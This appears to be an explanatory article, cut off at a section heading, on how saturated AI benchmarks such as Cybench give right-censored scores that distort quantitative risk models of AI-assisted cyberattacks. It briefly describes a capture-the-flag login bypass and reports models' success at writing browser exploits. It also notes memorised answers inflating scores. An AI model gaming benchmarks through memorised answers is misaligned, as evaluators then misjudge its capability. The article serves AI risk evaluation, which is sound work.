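# Estimating the Probability of Harm When an AI Model Scores at the Top of a Benchmark

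## Benchmark scores, risk models and the problem of the maximum score

AI researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored by the same rule for every model. Some researchers also use the scores to estimate the risk of harm, for example how likely a criminal group would be to break into a company's network with help from a model that has a given score. This method depends on scores continuing to rise with ability. But models improve fast, and when the best ones solve nearly every task, their scores are too close together for researchers to distinguish them by ability. Researchers call this saturation. The models keep improving after that, but the harm estimate stays at the value analysts assigned to the top score.

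### Scores and the capability behind them

A score is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model solved on a particular occasion, with particular tools. Capability, often written θ, is the underlying ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and nobody observes it directly.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the main example here, is a benchmark of 40 hacking tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, security contests in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve a secret string, the flag. The tasks cover fields such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). In one task, MOTP, the target is a login page with one-time passwords. Its source files reveal the username and password, both "admin", and a type-checking bug lets an attacker skip the one-time password. A model that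 exploits both flaws can read the flag. The model scores 1 for submitting the right string and 0 for anything else.

A language model can't run commands by itself, so Zhang and colleagues put each one inside an agent, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. The agent's design affected the scores. With three attempts per task, GPT-4o solved 17.5% of the tasks under the standard design but only 10% through an emulated terminal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 17.5% to 20%. These differences are small, since one task is worth 2.5 points, and chance may explain part of them, but the models and tasks were the same throughout. Scores also vary between testers. Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 17.5%, while TakeoverBench, a website that reproduces scores from Cybench's own leaderboard, lists it at 20%.

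Cybench is attractive for risk work because each task comes with a first solve time, the time that the fastest human team needed in the original competition. These times run from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and they predicted quite well what the models of 2024 could do. Without hints, 73% of the tasks with a first solve time of up to 11 minutes were solved by at least one model, and no model solved a task with a longer time. A score can therefore indicate how difficult a task a model can solve. First solve time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, however, since a tedious task can take a team hours without being hard.

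### From a score to an estimate of harm

A quantitative risk model splits a harm into quantities that people can estimate one at a time, the risk factors, and then combines them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models for cyberattacks, in a project that the organisation SaferAI led. The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each has four kinds of risk factor: the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. In the simplest form,

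expected annual damage = attackers × attempts × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability of success is itself a product, because the attacker has to get through a chain of steps: gaining access, running malicious code, moving through the network and so on. If B is the AI model's benchmark score and s₁ to sₙ are the steps, then

P(success | B) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B).

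As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 groups each attempt an attack 10 times a year, the attack has three steps with a 50% chance of success each, and a successful attack costs the victim $50,000. One attempt in eight then succeeds, and the expected damage is $6.25 million a year. If an AI model raises the chance of success at each step to 80%, about half the attempts succeed and the expected damage rises to $25.6 million a year, before counting any extra attackers or attempts. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, this moderate increase at each step roughly quadruples the expected damage, and errors in estimating the probabilities compound in the same way.

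Risk analysts call the change in a factor due to AI its uplift. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) could draw on incident reports and historical rates for the baseline without AI, but they had nothing comparable for the uplift. They acknowledge that there are few data on harm directly traceable to AI systems. They therefore ask experts to estimate the uplift and link the estimates to benchmark scores, so that the same estimates can be used for later AI models. They considered other evidence, including studies that compare people's performance with and without AI help. Such studies are more thorough, but they are expensive and apply only to the AI model studied, which newer models soon overtake.

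The questions have roughly this form: if a given task is the hardest that an AI model can solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to that model to succeed at this step? The experts answer using the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a structured elicitation procedure. They make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and revise them, and the analysts then combine the revised estimates. Every answer consists of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between those two. Collecting these answers is slow. For the ransomware scenario against small companies, which had ten risk factors and five levels of benchmark difficulty, Murray and colleagues needed 50 answers from each of nine experts in each round. For the other eight scenarios, they used language models to simulate experts.

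To combine the answers, the analysts fit a probability distribution to each expert's estimates. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. The resulting range of possible annual losses gives a probability of harm, such as the chance that losses exceed a given sum. The success probability of a single attack is also a probability of harm, in a narrower sense. Both depend on the benchmark score and on expert judgement. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage, which seems right given how widely the experts disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers.

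These calculations define an AI model's score as the hardest benchmark task it can complete. Each factor uses one of two benchmarks. Cybench is used mainly for factors that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities, for factors that involve exploiting live systems. On both, the highest possible score means that the AI model can reliably do every task. In the elicited estimates, total risk at that score is well above the risk from the best AI models of autumn 2025.

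### How Cybench filled up

Zhang and colleagues published the benchmark Cybench in August 2024 and meant it "to remain relevant for years to come". About 18 months later, in February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declared it saturated in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Two months later, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Mythos Preview that this model had solved every task it was given, in all ten trials of each.

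| Model | Release | Score on a single attempt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 20% | TakeoverBench |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% | TakeoverBench |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 60% | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93%, later corrected to 100% | Anthropic, Opus 4.6 card; Anthropic, Mythos Preview card |
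| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% | Anthropic, Mythos Preview card |

The figure to use for Opus 4.6 is 100% on a single attempt, although some accounts give 93% on a single attempt and 100% within 30. Both versions come from Anthropic. In February, Anthropic ran 37 of the 40 tasks 30 times each. On average, 93% of the runs succeeded, and every task was solved at least once, which is what "100% within 30 trials" means. Anthropic repeated the 93% in its card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model that scored 90%. The company then found that its grading had marked some correct submissions as wrong. The chart in the Mythos Preview card has the corrected results, and *Cybench*, a web page that transcribes the chart, gives them as 100% for Opus 4.6, 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, up from 79%.

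The corrected figures come from 35 tasks, because Anthropic had dropped two more for technical reasons. Dropping them can't fully explain the rise. Opus 4.6's failures in February added up to about 2.6 tasks' worth of runs, so some would have remained even if every run on the two dropped tasks had failed. The grading also contributed to the rise, and for Opus 4.5 it seems to have contributed a good deal.

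Missing tasks probably also explain the smaller discrepancy between TakeoverBench's score of 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic's 60%. About 22 solved tasks is 60% of 37 but 55% of 40, so the leaderboard seems to have counted the tasks that Anthropic never ran as failures. Because of the missing tasks, the perfect score of "40 out of 40" is a slight idealisation of the 35 out of 35 that Anthropic reported.

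Murray and colleagues made it a rule to use only benchmarks on which the best AI models score well below the maximum, because a saturated benchmark cannot distinguish between AI models. Cybench met that condition when they chose it, with the best AI model scoring 55 to 60%. It stopped meeting the condition about two months after the cyber risk models came out in December 2025.

### Two models with the same perfect score

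Suppose two AI models both solve all 40 Cybench tasks. One barely solves the hardest task, while the other could solve far harder ones. In a risk model whose only input is the Cybench score, B has the same value for both AI models. Every factor is therefore the same, and so is their product, the probability of harm. Adding BountyBench as an input helps only as long as the two AI models' scores on it still differ.

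Two AI models can also tie at lower scores. If each solves 55% of the tasks, they get the same estimate, but their failures limit how capable either can be. A perfect score includes no failures, so it sets a lower limit on capability but no upper limit. Statisticians call such a score a censored observation.

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, for example, both have a corrected Cybench score of 100%. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the models had to turn known vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. A risk model that uses only the Cybench score would give Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same risk estimate.

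Whether that is a serious mistake depends on the harm. An AI model well short of a perfect Cybench score may already give an amateur as much help with a convincing phishing email as any model could, in which case the same estimate for both models is correct. For an attack that needs a new browser exploit, the Firefox result suggests that the tied models differ greatly in risk. The size of the error depends on how steeply harm rises with capability beyond the hardest task, and Cybench does not measure capability in that range.

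Anyone who estimates the probability of harm given a perfect score therefore has to specify which AI model or models the estimate applies to. It could apply to a model that can do the benchmark's hardest task but nothing harder, to the average of all models that would get the same score, or to Mythos Preview in particular, given everything else its testers know. Using an average requires deciding which models to include. An expert's estimate for one of these cases could be badly wrong for another. Analysts also need to work out whether the estimate can be corrected, including how much they must assume about capabilities the benchmark cannot measure, what they can defend without those assumptions, and which further tests would be worth running.

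## When a top score is a censored observation

A measurement is censored when it narrows the true value to a range but doesn't pin it down. Statisticians distinguish several forms:

- Right censoring: the true value is at or above a known limit. When an arena with 20,000 seats sells out, at least 20,000 people wanted tickets.
- Left censoring: the true value is at or below a known limit. If a water test that can't detect less than 1 microgram of lead per litre finds none, the water has less than that.
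- Interval censoring: the true value is between two known limits. A patient who tested negative in January and positive in June caught the infection at some point in between.
- Top-coding: the record-keeper enters the limit in place of every value above it. In a US survey of the mid-1980s, a wage of $250,000 went into the data as $99,999.

If y* is the true value, y the recorded value and c the limit, right censoring means that

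y = y* when y* < c, and y = c when y* ≥ c.

Benchmark scores can be censored in any of the first three ways. Suppose a model solves every Cybench task with a first solve time of up to one hour and fails every task of two hours or more. The longest task it can manage is then between one and two hours, which is interval censoring. A perfect score is right-censored, and a score of zero is left-censored. Zeros become common when testers set a higher pass mark. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) re-scored results from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, with the contest winner's result as the pass mark. Of the models released by the end of 2025, 89% then scored zero on every task.

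Top-coding is the closest analogy to a saturated benchmark. According to IPUMS's *Income Components*, a guide to the survey's income data, the US Census Bureau altered high incomes so that nobody could identify the earners. From 1996 it replaced many of the highest incomes with the average for high earners of the same sex, ethnic group and working hours. The Bureau could calculate these averages because respondents had reported their real incomes, but nobody has the uncapped score of a model that solved all of Cybench.

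### Truncation, real limits and noise

In truncated data, the cases beyond the limit are missing altogether. *Limited Dependent Variables*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, uses the arena example to show why this matters. The arena sells out on a quarter of nights, average attendance is 18,000, and demand is assumed to follow a bell curve. If the average includes the sold-out nights, the data are censored, and average demand is 18,362 seats. If it leaves those nights out, the data are truncated, and average demand is 18,772 seats.

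Benchmark data become truncated when developers stop publishing scores on a benchmark that no longer separates their models. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 model cards for flagship models and found that the last one to report SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, appeared in April 2026. Those scores now leave out the newest models, which are probably the strongest. An analyst who deletes perfect scores because they seem uninformative creates the same gap and, according to the textbook chapter, only replaces censoring with truncation.

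Sometimes the limit is the real value. A household that spends nothing on holidays has spent exactly zero, and *Censored and truncated models*, another textbook chapter, separates this case from top-coding, where the limit isn't the real value. The two cases can be hard to tell apart. Health researchers rate quality of life on a scale with a maximum of 1, and many patients reach it. *Analysis of Health Utility Data When Some Subjects Attain the Upper Bound* points out that the usual models for censored data assume a patient's true value can be above 1, and examines what happens when that assumption is wrong.

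Whether a top benchmark score is censored depends on what the analyst wants to know. If the analyst only wants to know what share of these 40 tasks a model can solve, 100% is the complete answer. But risk models use the score as a proxy for capability, and a model that solves every task may be able to solve harder ones, so the score is censored.

Running a benchmark more times reduces noise but doesn't help with censoring. A model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next, so its score varies around some average, and more runs bring the estimate closer to that average. But a model that solves every task in ten runs will very likely solve every task in a thousand, and the testers will have learned nothing more about what it could do on harder tasks.

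We can test whether a score is right-censored by asking how a more capable model would score on the same benchmark. If it would score higher, the original score isn't right-censored. If it would get the same score, but would have scored higher with harder tasks or finer grading, the original score is right-censored because the benchmark can't show the difference between the models. If nothing could have raised the score because the measured quantity is already at its maximum, the limit is real and the score isn't censored.

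### Ties among top models

The test matters most when several leading models have nearly the same score. Those scores can be far below the maximum, even though people often call such a benchmark saturated.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation by two conditions. The top models' scores must be statistically indistinguishable, and they must be close to the highest score that seems attainable. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. To measure saturation, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a benchmark of n tasks:

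SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the expected size of chance differences between the two scores. The formula uses √n where a standard error would normally use n, a change Akhtar and colleagues made so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. R is the gap between the scores divided by SE. The index S is near 1 when the gap is small and falls toward 0 as the gap grows.

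They calculated S for 60 text-based benchmarks. It was at least 0.7, which they class as high, for 29 of them, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those. A benchmark's age and number of test questions predicted saturation most consistently. In the raw data, 43% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, against 55% of those more than five years old, a trend that wasn't statistically significant. The effect of age was clearer in a regression that included the other properties. Benchmarks assembled by experts seemed to stay unsaturated longer than others of similar age.

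Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference, and neither did asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice or avoiding templated questions. The result on private questions is weak evidence, since only four of the 60 benchmarks had them. The effect of size also needs care because n is part of the formula, so adding questions shrinks SE and lowers S even if the scores stay the same.

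The index covers only the first of the two conditions. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as their estimate of the ceiling, so the top model is always at the "ceiling", and they note that S can be high when scores are low. For instance, if five models score between 40% and 42% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, S is about 0.99, although all five fail more than half the tasks. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) found that most writing benchmarks had a high index with top scores well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores. Majumdar's explanation is that writing tasks don't specify what the reader wants, so no model can match the expected answer every time.

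The index can also be modest when censoring is severe. Anthropic's corrected Cybench scores for four Claude models are 100%, 100%, 96% and 89%, on 35 tasks. Using the fourth-best score in place of the fifth gives an S of about 0.48, in the middle of the scale, even though two of the four models are tied at the maximum. To tell whether a score is censored, an analyst has to check how close it is to the ceiling, which the index doesn't measure.

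Dong and colleagues show both situations in real data. In September 2026 the ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks, and none of the 45 pairs differed significantly. By the test above, these scores aren't censored, because the ten entries together solved 91% of the tasks. A model that combined their strengths would have scored more than ten points higher. The benchmark is too imprecise to rank the entries, and more tasks or trials would help.

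ALE-Bench's official score, by contrast, rewards every improvement in a contest result, and it separates the top ten models into three distinguishable groups. Dong and colleagues regraded the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models then passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten became a single group. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, but pass/fail grading censored their scores by recording only that they had passed. When the researchers again gave credit for results above the pass mark, the three groups reappeared.

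They found something similar on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, some of which measure performance but score it only as pass or fail. In one task, the model has to speed up a financial calculation. Three models passed on every run, but Claude Opus 5's median result was 10.9 times as fast as the original, while the other two reached 1.3 times. Cybench scores have no such measurement to recover, because a submitted flag is either right or wrong.

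### Faulty tasks, near-perfect scores and memorised answers

A benchmark's highest possible score can be below 100%. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for questions with ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key, or a grader that rejects correct answers, for example by accepting "4" but not "4.00". *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a case in LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning. One of its tasks asks how much tax somebody owes. The scoring formula rejects every answer when the correct amount is zero, as it is in four of the 96 test cases, so the best possible score on the task is 92 out of 96, or 95.8%.

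A score of 95.8% on that task counts as censored, because a more capable model would get the same score. An analyst who doesn't know about the fault would read the result as four failures and conclude that the model's ability falls short of the four hardest cases, a limit the data don't support. Anthropic's grading error on Cybench had the same effect.

Testers have to find the faulty tasks to know the real ceiling. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends suspecting the task or its grader when a model fails every one of many trials. But the task may be sound and just too hard, so someone still has to check each suspected task by hand. Removing hard tasks on suspicion alone would lower the ceiling and make censoring worse.

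Wrong answer keys can lower the highest score a model can reach by answering correctly. If a benchmark has many mislabelled questions, a perfect score could also be a sign that a model has learned the errors in the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model of question difficulty to find such questions. One is a multiple-choice arithmetic problem whose correct answer, 240, isn't among the options, so a model that works out the right answer has no advantage over one that guesses.

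Graders that are too lenient cause the opposite problem. Dong and colleagues found that stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median entry's passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* also reports that the official evaluator for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, ignores any question for which the model's answer is missing, so a model could get a perfect score without answering every question. In both cases the score overstates the model's capability, so "at least this capable" is too strong a conclusion.

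A score of 96%, such as the corrected Cybench score of Claude Sonnet 4.6, isn't censored if every task works, because a better model could still score higher, though by only four points. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* (Šimkovic, Träuble and Hutson, 2019) contrasts two kinds of ceiling. In the Tobit model, the standard model for censored data, the measurement is accurate up to the limit and then stops. In the other kind, the measurement gradually becomes less sensitive near the limit, and scores bunch up. Speed behaves this way near the speed of light, where each further push adds less.

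Benchmark scores usually bunch near the top, where a given gain in capability raises the score less. Suppose the expected score follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is capability. A one-unit gain in θ raises a 50% score to 73%, or about nine more tasks out of 40, but raises a 96% score only to 98.5%, or one more task. On 40 tasks, the standard error is about 8 points at 50% and 3 points at 96%. Testers would therefore notice the gain in the middle of the scale, where it is about three times the standard error, but probably not at the top, where it is smaller than the standard error. A 96% score includes a few failures, but they give only a little evidence about the upper limit of the model's capability. Treating that score as an exact measurement would be almost as misleading as treating a perfect score as one.

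Memorised answers are the most awkward case. If a published solution to a Cybench task, including the flag, was in a model's training data, the model could submit the flag without breaking into anything. Akhtar and colleagues note that public benchmarks carry this risk, and training a model on test questions can easily inflate its score. They also argue that developers can raise scores without any leak by optimising against the same benchmark for years. A right-censored score is supposed to show that capability is at least c, but a memorised score doesn't show even that, because the model might fail new tasks of the same difficulty.

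Treating a censored score as exact tends to bias the harm estimate downward, while taking a memorised score at face value tends to bias it upward. Before correcting for censoring, it is therefore worth checking that the model can also solve fresh tasks of similar difficulty.

### Token limits and AISI's time horizons

Testers also limit how many attempts a model gets or how many tokens (fragments of text) it may read and write. These limits lower scores, so a model has to be more capable to reach the ceiling. Opus 4.6, for example, originally scored 93% on Cybench with a single attempt but reached the 100% ceiling within 30 attempts.

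The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a token limit for this purpose. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes AISI's suite of hacking tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would take. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a set reliability, here 80%. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

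A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%, so to estimate it AISI needs tasks that are too long for the model as well as tasks it can do. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and when AISI removed the token limit, it solved the sixth every time too. With so few failures, AISI can't tell from the data how much longer a task would have to be before the models became unreliable. AISI reports very large upper error bars for both models, and says that without the token limit the horizons would be impossible to calculate.

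The limit of 2.5 million tokens makes models comparable over time, but it also censors results. If a model runs out of tokens, the testers learn only that it needed more. A real attacker may be willing to pay for far more, and AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulated attacks. So a horizon measured under the limit underestimates what the model could do for a well-funded attacker.

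A summary of Mythos Preview's result would have the form: "With 2.5 million tokens per task, the model completes tasks of at least L hours with 80% reliability, on tasks like those in this suite. The suite gives no upper limit." Twelve hours, the length of the longest task, would be a risky choice for L, even though the model solved that task every time. There are only six long tasks, and a model that could reliably solve just 80% of such tasks would still have about a 26% chance of solving all six. The lower end of AISI's uncertainty range would be a safer choice, but it may still be somewhat high, because AISI calculates the range by repeatedly resampling its own tasks and runs, and resampling an unbroken series of successes never produces a failure.

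The wording also affects forecasts. In February 2026 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since come out well above that trend. If an analyst recorded 12 hours as the exact horizon of Mythos Preview and of every stronger model after it, the trend line would level off at 12 hours, and progress would seem to have stopped where AISI ran out of longer tasks. If the analyst recorded "at least L hours" instead, the results would be compatible with steady or even faster growth, and the analyst would need other evidence to tell which.

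## What a perfect score says about a model's capability

A perfect score is compatible with many levels of capability, though not equally with all of them. To see which levels it makes unlikely, treat the 40 Cybench tasks as a random draw from a large pool of similar tasks, and let p be the share of the pool that a model can solve. If the tasks are independent, the probability of solving all 40 is p⁴⁰. A model with p = 0.90 would manage this about 1.5% of the time, and a model with p = 0.98 about 45% of the time. The 95% lower limit is the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

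p⁴⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.93.

A score of 40 out of 40 sets no upper limit below 1 on a model's success rate, because a model that never fails would get the same score. For the 35 tasks that Anthropic ran, the lower limit is slightly weaker, at about 0.92.

Surgeons have the same problem when a complication has never happened. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a shortcut for estimating how high the risk could still be, which is to divide 3 by the number of operations without the complication. For 40 tasks without a failure, this gives an upper limit of 7.5% on the failure rate, close to the exact limit of 7.2%.

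The error bars that AI researchers usually report don't work for a perfect score. The standard error of a success rate is √[p(1 − p)/n], which is zero when the observed rate is 100%, so the interval shrinks to a point and suggests certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out this failure and shows that the method is unreliable on small benchmarks generally. In its simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends using the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval instead. For 40 out of 40, both have a lower end of about 0.91, which is a little below 0.93 because these intervals split the 5% error between their two ends.

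All these figures assume 40 independent tasks, but the Cybench tasks come from only four competitions. In the extreme case, where success on one task guaranteed success on every other task from the same competition, the data would amount to four independent results, and the lower limit would fall to 0.05^(1/4), or about 0.47. The real limit is somewhere between 0.47 and 0.93. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction for related questions, which made the standard error up to three times as large on real benchmarks. The correction can't help with a perfect score because it uses the differences between individual results and the average, and here every result equals the average.

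### Repeating the same tasks

Suppose testers run each of the 40 tasks 30 times and the model succeeds in all 1,200 runs. If these were 1,200 independent tasks, the lower limit would be 99.75%. That is a valid limit for the model's average success rate on these 40 tasks, but not for its success rate on new ones.

Miller separates the two sources of uncertainty. If a benchmark has n questions and the model answers each one K times, then

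variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance between runs / K) / n.

Running the benchmark more times reduces only the variance in the score that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and even unlimited runs remove only two thirds of the total variance. The remaining third comes from which questions the benchmark includes.

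Thirty successes on each task show that the model didn't just get lucky. The 0.93 then becomes a lower limit on the share of similar tasks that the model can solve reliably, which is a stronger claim than one about single attempts. But it applies only to tasks like those in the benchmark. To draw conclusions about harder tasks, an analyst has to assume how success on easy tasks relates to success on hard ones.

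### Capability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, supplies such a relation. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, which places capability θ and task difficulty b on the same scale. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns*, which applies the theory to language software, gives the formula as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

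*Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) also explains that b is the capability at which a test-taker has a 50% chance of solving the task. With b = 0, the formula is the S-shaped curve used earlier for expected scores. The scale is measured in logits, and a model three logits above a task's difficulty solves it 95% of the time.

For 40 independent tasks of difficulty 0, the probability of a perfect score is

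L(θ) = [1 / (1 + e^(−θ))]⁴⁰.

The likelihood is the probability of the observed score as a function of the model's capability, θ, with the score held fixed. It shows how well each level of capability explains that score.

| Capability θ | Chance of solving one task | Probability of a perfect score | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | about 1 in a trillion | 10 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.006 | 4.2 |
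| 3 | 95.3% | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The likelihood of a perfect score rises steeply as capability θ goes from 2 to 5, then flattens out just below 1. It keeps rising slightly, because a more capable model is always at least slightly more likely to solve every problem. The slope of the log-likelihood is 40 × (1 − P), which is positive for every finite θ, so the best-fitting capability is infinite.

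A perfect score is weak evidence for enormous capability over moderate capability. A model with unlimited capability would get a perfect score with probability 1, and a model at θ = 5 would do so with probability 0.76, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3 to 1. The score is much stronger evidence against low capability. The 95% lower limit of 0.93 corresponds to θ = 2.55, and a model at θ = 2 would almost never get a perfect score.

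The narrow range of success rates from 0.93 to 1 corresponds to capabilities from 2.55 to infinity, and differences within that range matter for harder tasks. Models at θ = 4 and θ = 8 could both easily score 40 out of 40 on the benchmark, but on a task of difficulty 6, the first succeeds 12% of the time and the second 88%.

The last column of the table shows how much we can learn about a model from the test at each level. For tasks of difficulty 0, the information is 40 × P × (1 − P), and one over its square root approximates the standard error of a capability estimate. The standard error is about 0.3 logits at θ = 0, about 3 at θ = 6, and nearly 9 at θ = 8. The approximation is crude at the two higher levels, but the error grows because a task is informative only when its outcome is uncertain.

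The same problem affects indices that combine many benchmarks. Anthropic uses item response theory to calculate a general capability index from hundreds of benchmarks and about 300 models. Most of those benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its index value had unusually large error bars. Adding benchmarks reduces the uncertainty only if some of them are hard enough for the model to fail.

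Changing the scale on which capability is measured doesn't help separate test-takers with perfect scores. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, compares a scale that runs from 0 to 1 with one that runs to infinity, and writes of statistical models that "no model can separate examinees whose data are identical." In one simulation, Choi made the test-takers more capable until a quarter of them got perfect scores. Among the top fifth, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability fell from about 0.54 to 0.28 on both scales. The number of distinct estimates also fell on both, from nearly 370 to 43.

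The Rasch formula can also mislead an analyst who counts repeated runs as new tasks. With 1,200 successes instead of 40, the lower limit on θ rises from 2.55 to 6.0. The formula assumes that near-perfect reliability on easy tasks implies success on harder ones. But an AI model with one dependable technique for a task may succeed every time and still be unable to do anything harder, so it is safer to count each task once.

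### The same score under two priors

Because the likelihood has no peak, it can't give a finite estimate of θ on its own. Bayesian analysts add a prior, a probability distribution for θ that describes what they believed before seeing the score. They multiply the prior by the likelihood and rescale the result to get the posterior, which describes what they believe afterwards.

Two analysts might both expect a new model to be at about θ = 3. The first thinks new models stay close to the trend and uses a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The second thinks large jumps are common and uses a standard deviation of 3. Both then learn that the model solved all 40 tasks.

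| | Narrow prior | Wide prior |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that θ is above 6, before the score | 0.1% | 16% |
| Chance that θ is above 6, after the score | 0.6% | 43% |
| Average θ after the score | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| Central 90% range after the score | 2.8 to 5.2 | 3.4 to 9.3 |

The analysts disagree mainly about how strong the model could be. The upper ends of their ranges differ by about 4 logits, while the lower ends differ by only 0.6. If an attack requires θ above 6, the first analyst would consider the model very unlikely to manage it, and the second would put the probability near 50%.

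The perfect score did little to settle this disagreement. The first analyst now considers a capability above 6 about four times as likely as before, and the second nearly three times as likely, but their initial probabilities differed by more than a factor of a hundred. Above 6, the likelihood varies only between 0.91 and 1, so each posterior has almost exactly the same shape there as its prior. More runs of the same tasks wouldn't bring the analysts closer together. To agree, they would need results from harder tasks, or evidence of how capable models that reach the ceiling tend to be.

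Even a vague prior can strongly affect the estimate when no events have been observed. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compare several priors that statisticians call noninformative because they are meant to have little effect on the answer. When the data include plenty of both events and non-events, the choice between these priors rarely matters. But after 20 trials with no events, the upper 95% limit on the event's probability ranges from almost zero to 13%, depending on the prior. Winkler and colleagues therefore argue for priors that use real knowledge. Their advice is sound for AI models too, although knowledge of how capable the next model might be is much harder to get than knowledge of drug reactions.

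### When "at least c" is good enough

Right censoring, as defined earlier, rules out every capability below c. The item response model has no sharp cutoff, and the probability of a perfect score rises gradually from 5% at θ = 2.6 to 50% at 4.05 and 95% at 6.7. If an analyst wants a single value for c, 4.05 is a reasonable choice.

With this cut-off, the analyst with the wide prior gets an average θ of 6.1 instead of 5.9, and a 44% chance of a capability above 6 instead of 43%. These differences are too small to matter. For the analyst with the narrow prior, the cut-off raises the average from 4.0 to 4.6 and rules out values that contain more than half of the posterior probability. The cut-off is therefore a good approximation when the prior is wide compared with the soft zone, which here spans about four logits. It also works well when the tasks discriminate sharply, so that a small gain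 in capability turns near-certain failure into near-certain success.

Adding tasks of the same difficulty raises the lower limit on capability but doesn't make it any sharper. For large θ, the likelihood is close to exp(−n × e^(−θ)), where n is the number of tasks. Doubling n shifts the curve toward higher θ by about 0.7 logits and leaves its width unchanged.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so the limit depends mainly on the hardest ones. Suppose 39 tasks have difficulty 0 and one has difficulty 6. The 50% point rises from 4.05 to 6.2, and the soft zone widens to about five logits because the model might have solved the hard task by luck. If the testers later find that the model had memorised the flag for that task, the limit falls back to about 4. Difficulty also varies widely in Cybench, so the limit implied by a perfect score there probably depends on a few tasks too. The hardest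 tasks are therefore especially worth checking for leaks and lenient grading.

### How test designers handle perfect scores

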